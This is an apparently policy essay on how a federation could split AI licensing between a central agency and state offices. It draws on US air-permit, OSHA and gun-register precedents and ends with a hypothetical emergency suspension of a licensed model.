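Federal inaction is the strongest reason to give states a role. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called state lawmakers a "backstop" while Congress has stalled, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The administration has also opposed states that tried to regulate AI themselves. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February the White House told a state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

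The FRONTIER Act would concentrate a lot of power in the Commerce Department, whose independence is in dispute. According to Lau and colleagues, House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions about a company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. The department has said it followed proper procedure, and the inquiry may find nothing wrong. But a country deciding who may suspend an AI model should plan for the possibility that the responsible official has a conflict of interest.

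A second enforcer has costs too. State attorneys general are mostly elected, and suing a famous AI company is good publicity.

The bill tries to prevent duplicate lawsuits by pausing a state's case against a company when the US attorney general sues over the same violations, and by barring states from starting one while the federal case is under way. A federal government that wanted to protect a developer could exploit this by filing a weak case and settling it cheaply, because the state's case would resume only if a court dismissed the federal one without a binding decision on the merits. Letting states object to a settlement before a judge approves it would help prevent this.

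The next few years should produce better evidence. If the bill passes in either form, several states and the Commerce Department will receive reports about the same incidents. Researchers could then count the cases in which a state acted and the federal government did not, and check whether the courts upheld the state's action. Many successful cases would justify a permanent state role, while many dismissals would count against it. In either case, a state attorney general can be a useful second enforcer without issuing licences.

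### A handful of developers, mostly in California

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area. If each developer applied to its home state, California would administer most frontier licences. California has as much technical talent to draw on as any state, but it also has the most to lose from refusing a licence.

Under the FRONTIER Act's standard for assessors, mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A California official could in good faith see larger benefits than a Vermont official, so fifty state offices applying that standard would often disagree.

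The number of developers could grow, because cheaper computing will let more companies train models above the threshold of 10^26 calculations. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them, which should keep the list fairly short. New York's register will give an early count of the large developers in 2027, and their transparency reports will show how many new models they release. If the count reached several hundred companies in a dozen states, several licensing offices would be reasonable. Fifty would still be too many, unless the licence also covered the hospitals, employers and other organisations that use AI.

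## Which rules keep many licensing offices consistent?

A country whose AI rules cover hospitals and employers as well as frontier developers will probably need many offices. It can keep their decisions similar by sorting applications when they arrive, guiding or checking the offices while they decide, and correcting mistakes afterwards. It needs some of each, because a common test does little if nobody checks how offices apply it, and an audit does little if the auditor can't get mistakes corrected.

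### Sending the gravest cases to the centre

A tier rule sorts applications before anyone assesses them. The national agency handles the few AI systems whose failure could harm the whole country, and state or sector regulators handle the rest. Small offices then avoid the cases they are least able to judge, and a developer's home state cannot go easy on it in the high-risk cases. The main drawback is that the national agency has to keep scarce specialists on staff even in months when few applications arrive.

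Tiered rules tend to fail at the threshold between tiers. Under American air pollution law, for example, a plant can stay out of the strictest tier by accepting a limit on its emissions, but if it then ignores the limit, it is in the wrong tier. The Environmental Protection Agency's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, found deficiencies in how regional offices oversaw such plants. It partly blamed the agency's reliance on unenforceable guidance.

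An AI developer could stay in a lower tier by training a model with slightly less computing power than the threshold, or by promising to keep a dangerous function switched off. The national agency therefore needs the power to take over any lower-tier case, and state offices should be required to refer doubtful cases to it.

### Binding criteria and a common form

Binding criteria specify which tests every office must use and what counts as a pass. The hard part is deciding how closely state rules must match national ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this with compatibility categories. Workplace safety regulation uses a looser standard, under which state rules must be "at least as effective" as national ones.

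That wording allowed a long dispute, which OSHA's *Arizona State Plan for Occupational Safety and Health; Proposed Reconsideration and Revocation* (2022) describes. In 2012 Arizona's legislature required home builders to protect workers from falls only at heights of 15 feet or more, while the federal rule started at 6 feet. Arizona returned to the federal height only after OSHA formally rejected its rule in 2015. An AI law should set the same numerical limits and safety tests everywhere and let states differ on matters such as office procedure.

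A common form prevents simpler inconsistencies, such as one office leaving out a detail that another includes. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Substantial Changes Needed in Implementation and Oversight of Title V Permits* (2005) examined 40 air permits, ten from each of four states, and found that 22 contained wording inspectors might struggle to enforce. Some permits required plants to follow "manufacturer's specifications" without giving a minimum, and others required tests without saying how often. North Carolina had two such permits, while Ohio and Texas had seven each. The samples are small, but a required field for the testing interval would have prevented some of these problems. An AI form could require the model's version number, the tests it passed, the date of the next test and a contact number that is staffed at night.

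If every office uses the same test, every office shares its weaknesses, and the test goes out of date. State safety programmes normally have six months to adopt a new federal standard, but only 30 days for an emergency one. Even 30 days could be too long for AI, so state law should adopt the national test by reference, including later changes, wherever the constitution allows.

### One shared register

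A shared register lets each office see the others' decisions, so an applicant cannot hide a refusal. It also lets a buyer check whether a licence is still valid. Germany and Australia have both tried to connect local gun records, with very different results.

Germany's National Weapons Register has operated since 1 January 2013. A federal office runs it, and all 550 local weapons authorities send it details of gun owners and their guns, according to a paper published by the Bundestag. In its 2012 bill, the government estimated the set-up cost at about €1.75 million and planned to reuse the federal office's existing computer systems. All the offices exchange data in a common format, which the interior ministry still updates. A recent version is the Bundesministerium des Innern und für Heimat's *Datenaustauschstandard XWaffe V2.8* (2025).

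The register at first covered only guns in private hands. A 2019 bill, published by the Bundestag, extended it to cover a weapon's entire life cycle.

Australia has taken much longer. Its governments first agreed on the need for a national register after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, but Farrall (2023) found that they still had none 27 years later. They had a network for sharing police records, but not every state used it or contributed data. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission's *Australian Firearms Information Network and National Firearms Identification Database* explains that the network couldn't supply new information instantly, because police forces uploaded their records at different times.

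Because of these gaps, a man whose gun licence New South Wales had suspended could still buy ammunition in Queensland, where dealers had no way to check licences from other states. In December 2022, he was one of the attackers who killed two police officers and a local resident at Wieambilla, Queensland.

Australia's governments agreed to build the register in December 2023. The national government committed A$161.3 million over four years, according to the Department of Finance, and the states are contributing too. Almost A$100 million will go on upgrading systems, according to AAP's *National gun register to be established by 2028*. Some of those systems badly need upgrading. iTnews' *Qld's firearms register slammed for data failings, poor integration* reports that auditors found backlogs and out-of-date licence records in Queensland. In *National Firearms Register*, the Department of Home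 Affairs expects the register to be working in mid-2028, 32 years after Port Arthur.

The two budgets aren't comparable, because the German figure covers only the central system, while the Australian one includes work on state systems. Germany also had an easier task, since its local offices all apply one national weapons law. In Australia, ACT Policing's *National Firearms Register* notes that each state and territory will keep its own registry and laws. Still, agreeing on a data format before offices build their own systems costs less than connecting incompatible systems later, and most countries can still do this for AI.

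But a complete register doesn't make decisions consistent. Germany's local offices still judge whether a gun owner is reliable. According to the Bundestag, when members of parliament asked about data used in these checks, the federal government said it had no such information because the states are responsible for the local offices.

A register also can't correct a licence that was lawful but unwise. The Irish Times' *Inquiry into Bondi Beach attack and anti-Semitism recommends gun reforms* (2026) reports that one of the two men accused of killing 15 people at Bondi Beach in December 2025 had a licence for the guns. The inquiry urged Australia's governments to prioritise nationally consistent gun laws.

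### A central veto with a deadline

China's regulator reviews every filing that a province forwards. A lighter arrangement lets the state's decision stand unless the national agency objects in time. The United States has used this arrangement since the 1990s for large sources of air pollution, such as refineries, which need an operating permit known as a Title V permit. State or local agencies issue most of these permits.

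Szabo (2026), in *Guidance on Streamlining Title V Operating Permit Reviews*, sets out most of the steps:

1. The state publishes a draft permit and normally gives the public at least 30 days to comment.
2. The state sends the proposed permit to the EPA, which has 45 days to object. If it objects in writing within that time, the state may not issue the permit.
3. If the EPA doesn't object, the state can issue the permit. Members of the public then have 60 days after the end of the EPA's review period to petition it to object after all.
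4. The EPA is supposed to answer a petition within 60 days. If it agrees with the petitioner, the state must correct the permit.

The comment period and the EPA's review take 75 days if one follows the other. They can also run at the same time, but the EPA's 45 days restart if the public raises significant points.

The EPA rarely uses its veto. The 2005 audit found that two of its ten regional offices had each objected to at least 50 permits since the programme began. Four had each objected to three or fewer, and four had never objected. By mid-2004 states and local agencies had issued about 15,700 first permits. If the two highest totals were close to 50, the EPA objected to fewer than one permit in a hundred.

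The small number of objections could mean that the states did good work, that the EPA settled problems informally, or that it left many permits unreviewed. All three probably played a part. Officials in every region told the auditors that they preferred to avoid formal objections, and two regions had got changes by threatening to object. The veto was meant to keep the states consistent, but over two years the regions reviewed only about a quarter of the proposed permits, and the share varied from 90 percent in one region to a single permit out of 181 in another.

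These figures are two decades old, but light review is still official policy. Szabo, who heads the EPA's air office, told regions in a May 2026 memo that they need not examine every permit thoroughly. A region that doesn't plan to review a permit at all can immediately tell the state that it has no objection. Szabo added that not objecting to a permit doesn't mean the EPA has approved it.

Partial review gives much less protection than full review. In the earlier example, the central agency would cut the 5 percent error rate to 0.25 percent by reviewing every case, but only to 3.8 percent by reviewing a random quarter of them.

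The EPA was also slow to answer public petitions. The auditors identified 53 petitions that it had to answer within 60 days, and it missed the deadline every time. It answered 45 of them, taking almost 17 months on average. A permit stays valid while a petition is pending, so under a similar system an AI model could be in use for more than a year before anyone reconsidered its approval.

A veto with a deadline suits routine uses of AI, where a state can safely go ahead if the central agency doesn't object in time. For the most dangerous models, the law should require the central agency's explicit approval. In either case, the agency should publish how many cases it examined and how many it blocked.

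### Audits with published results

An audit can reveal patterns that a review of one application would miss, such as an office that never refuses anyone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's programme reviews show that such audits can work. The EPA, however, had trouble publishing its early audits of state air programmes. Between October 2002 and December 2004, its regional offices evaluated 31 state and local programmes but issued final reports on only 14, although guidance called for a report within 90 days of each visit. Some regions seemed to be waiting until the agencies had corrected their problems, so the public learned of a weakness only after it was fixed. EPA headquarters had no direct authority to make the regions finish their reports.

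It would help if the law set a date for publishing each audit and let the audited office add its reply. The auditor should also send identical test files to every office, because ordinary files differ too much for a fair comparison. The offices mustn't know which files are tests, or they will take more care with them. If an auditor sent ten test files a year to each of sixteen state offices and each file took 50 hours to assess, the work would take 8,000 hours a year, or about five full-time posts.

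### One body for appeals

If appeals go to different courts, those courts can interpret the same national rule differently. Air permits have this weakness. EPA's *Participate in the Permitting Process* explains that challenges to a state-issued permit go to that state's courts, while challenges to an EPA-issued permit go to the agency's appeals board and then to the federal courts. People can also petition the EPA about a state's permit.

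A single national tribunal would give every office one set of precedents. It would need members who understand AI, and it could become a bottleneck if many applicants appealed. A tribunal that hears appeals only from refused applicants will mostly correct decisions that were too strict, which could gradually make licensing more lenient. The central agency, other offices and people whom an AI system might harm should therefore be able to appeal against approvals.

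### Secure funding

Title V was meant to be funded by fees on polluters. EPA Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced EPA Oversight Needed to Address Risks From Declining Clean Air Act* (2014) surveyed nine of the largest permitting agencies and found that annual fees fell short of costs 62 percent of the time from 2008 to 2012. The problem continued, with nine of the ten EPA regions naming falling revenue as a key challenge in reviews that the EPA Office of Inspector General (2022) examined. Some regions also reported that state legislatures had taken surplus permit money for other purposes, such as closing a budget deficit.

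An AI office needs a basic grant that covers a minimum team, plus fees to cover busy years. The law should keep the money in an account that the legislature can't use for anything else. National grants give the central agency some influence, but cutting a grant is a poor punishment for an office that is weak because it can't afford inspectors.

### Taking the work back

Step-in power is the last resort when an office keeps failing. American agencies have this power over many state programmes but hardly ever use it. Hammond and Markell (2013) studied 58 petitions, filed between 1987 and 2011, that asked the EPA to withdraw a state's authority to run an environmental programme. The EPA began formal proceedings on its own initiative in response to only four, and none ended in withdrawal. Among petitions with a measurable time to a final response, the average was 4.4 years and the longest was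 14. Outside these petitions, the EPA partly withdrew its approval of 34 air permit programmes in California in 2002.

Hammond and Markell found that many of the petitions led to changes. In one, filed in 2008, a citizens' group complained that Illinois was failing to control water pollution from large livestock farms. The EPA investigated, found in 2010 that the state was breaking federal law, and agreed on a plan of corrections with it in 2011.

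Agencies avoid withdrawing a state's authority mainly because they would then have to do the state's work themselves. The legal scholar Ronald Krotoszynski wrote that the EPA reacted with "abject horror" when a state offered to return part of a programme. Members of Congress also tend to defend their states. The EPA has a further reason not to formally find that a state has failed and hasn't corrected the problem, because the law then requires it to take over. Courts have mostly refused to force the EPA to start the withdrawal process.

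OSHA's dispute with Arizona shows that threatening to revoke a state's approval can get it to change a rule. Arizona had run its workplace safety programme with full federal approval since 1985. OSHA first proposed to revoke that approval in 2014 over the rule on falls. Arizona gave way on that rule but then fell behind on others. It didn't raise its fines to match federal ones, and in 2021 it didn't adopt adequate emergency rules to protect health workers from COVID-19.

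OSHA proposed revocation again in April 2022. By July, Arizona had reported that it had adopted overdue safety standards and passed laws that tied its fines to federal levels and allowed emergency rules, according to OSHA's *Arizona State Plan for Occupational Safety and Health* (2023). OSHA dropped the proposal in February 2023.

The threat worked within months, after years of reminders had failed, but its effect on Arizona's rules was clearer than its effect on inspections. OSHA (2023) acknowledged recent reports that the state was carrying out fewer inspections. It withdrew the proposal anyway because its original notice hadn't covered that issue, and said it was working with the state on the problem.

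After revocation, Arizona could have kept its programme, but OSHA would have regained the power to enforce safety law alongside it. Ending the programme would have been a separate and expensive step. The federal government pays at most half the cost of a state programme, according to AIHA's *Federal OSHA to Leave Arizona State Plan in Place* (2023), but would have to pay the full cost if it took over.

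An AI law could make step-in power easier to use by letting the central agency take over one task at a time, such as clearing a backlog of applications. The agency would also need spare staff. If each state office has five specialists, a reserve of ten could replace the specialists in two offices at once. The reserve could carry out audits the rest of the time.

### Three applicants in a hypothetical regime

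Suppose a federation of sixteen states adopts all these tools. A developer wants to release a new frontier model, a hospital wants to use it to summarise patients' records, and a small firm wants to use it in a product that drafts business letters. The deadlines in the table are illustrative, and no country has tested this combination of tools.

| | Frontier developer | Hospital | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
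| What it needs | National licence | Approval for this use | Registration |
| Who decides | Central AI agency | National health regulator | Office in its home state |
| Time limit | 90 days | 60 days | 10 days |
| If the office misses the limit | The developer must wait, but the tribunal can order a decision | The hospital must wait, but the tribunal can order a decision | The firm may start |
| Central check | A second team runs its own tests | The AI agency has 15 of the 60 days to object | Random audits |

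The developer sends the central agency its training records, safety tests and security plans. Two teams assess the model separately. If the country gets 40 applications a year and each team spends 300 hours per application, the agency needs about 15 full-time assessors. Frontier reviews could easily take longer, but even three times as many assessors would fit in one office.

The hospital shows the health regulator how well the model summarizes its patients' records, which staff will check the summaries, and what it will do if the model becomes unavailable. It doesn't have to prove again that the model is safe to release. The AI agency can object only if the hospital has misunderstood the model's limits.

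A small firm fills in an online form that all the offices share. It states that it has not retrained the model and that the tool does not affect anyone's health, credit or job. The state office checks that the firm's answers match the product. If the state has declined to take part, a federal office does the same work, as federally appointed officers did for gun licences in some Canadian provinces.

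### When an office makes a mistake

The state office is the most likely to make mistakes, because it handles the most cases in the least time. Suppose the firm's tool also ranks job applicants and the office overlooks this. An auditor who notices can move the product to a higher tier in the shared register. The firm must then switch off the ranking feature until the employment regulator approves it, but can keep selling the rest of the tool.

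Random audits will miss most products registered in too low a tier. If the states register 8,000 products a year and 2 percent belong in a higher tier, an audit of 5 percent would find about eight of the 160. Licensing offices can use that result to estimate roughly how common the mistake is, but they have to find most of the other cases through complaints and incident reports.

The hospital can appeal if the health regulator wrongly refuses it, but a wrongful approval is more dangerous. If the summaries sometimes leave out allergies, the hospital reports the first case, the regulator suspends that use, and the register shows which other hospitals use the same version in the same way.

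A mistake by the central agency is the hardest to correct, because no office ranks above it and its licence covers the whole country. Any state or sector regulator should be able to demand a new assessment, get a reasoned answer within 14 days, and appeal to the tribunal if it finds the answer unconvincing.

### When a dangerous capability appears overnight

At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a researcher finds that a licensed model can break into company networks when a user connects it to an ordinary coding tool. The model hasn't changed since the agency approved it, but the agency's tests didn't include that tool.

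The developer must tell the central agency at once. A duty officer there can suspend the model immediately, without asking the states, and the order lapses after 14 days unless the tribunal confirms it. The register sends a warning to every regulator and registered company that relies on that version of the model. State offices make no decisions here, but they can help small firms understand the warning.

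A total shutdown might harm patients if doctors depend on the summaries. The hospital's copy can't use the coding tool, so the duty officer could let it keep running while blocking the public service. That works only if the developer can cut off some groups of customers without cutting off the rest. Anthropic couldn't do this at short notice in June 2026, so the licence should require the developer to demonstrate selective shutdown before release.

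By Monday the agency has added the coding tool to its national test, which applies in every office at once. It then retests other licensed models, starting with the most widely used. The small firm's letter-writing tool stays offline until the developer fixes the model or the firm switches to another one. Switching requires a new registration and means up to ten more days without sales.

None of this would recall a model already published for download, so the agency could do little more than warn the owners of vulnerable networks. Before a developer releases a model this way, the agency should test it with a wide range of tools and refuse the licence if it can't rule out a danger of this size.
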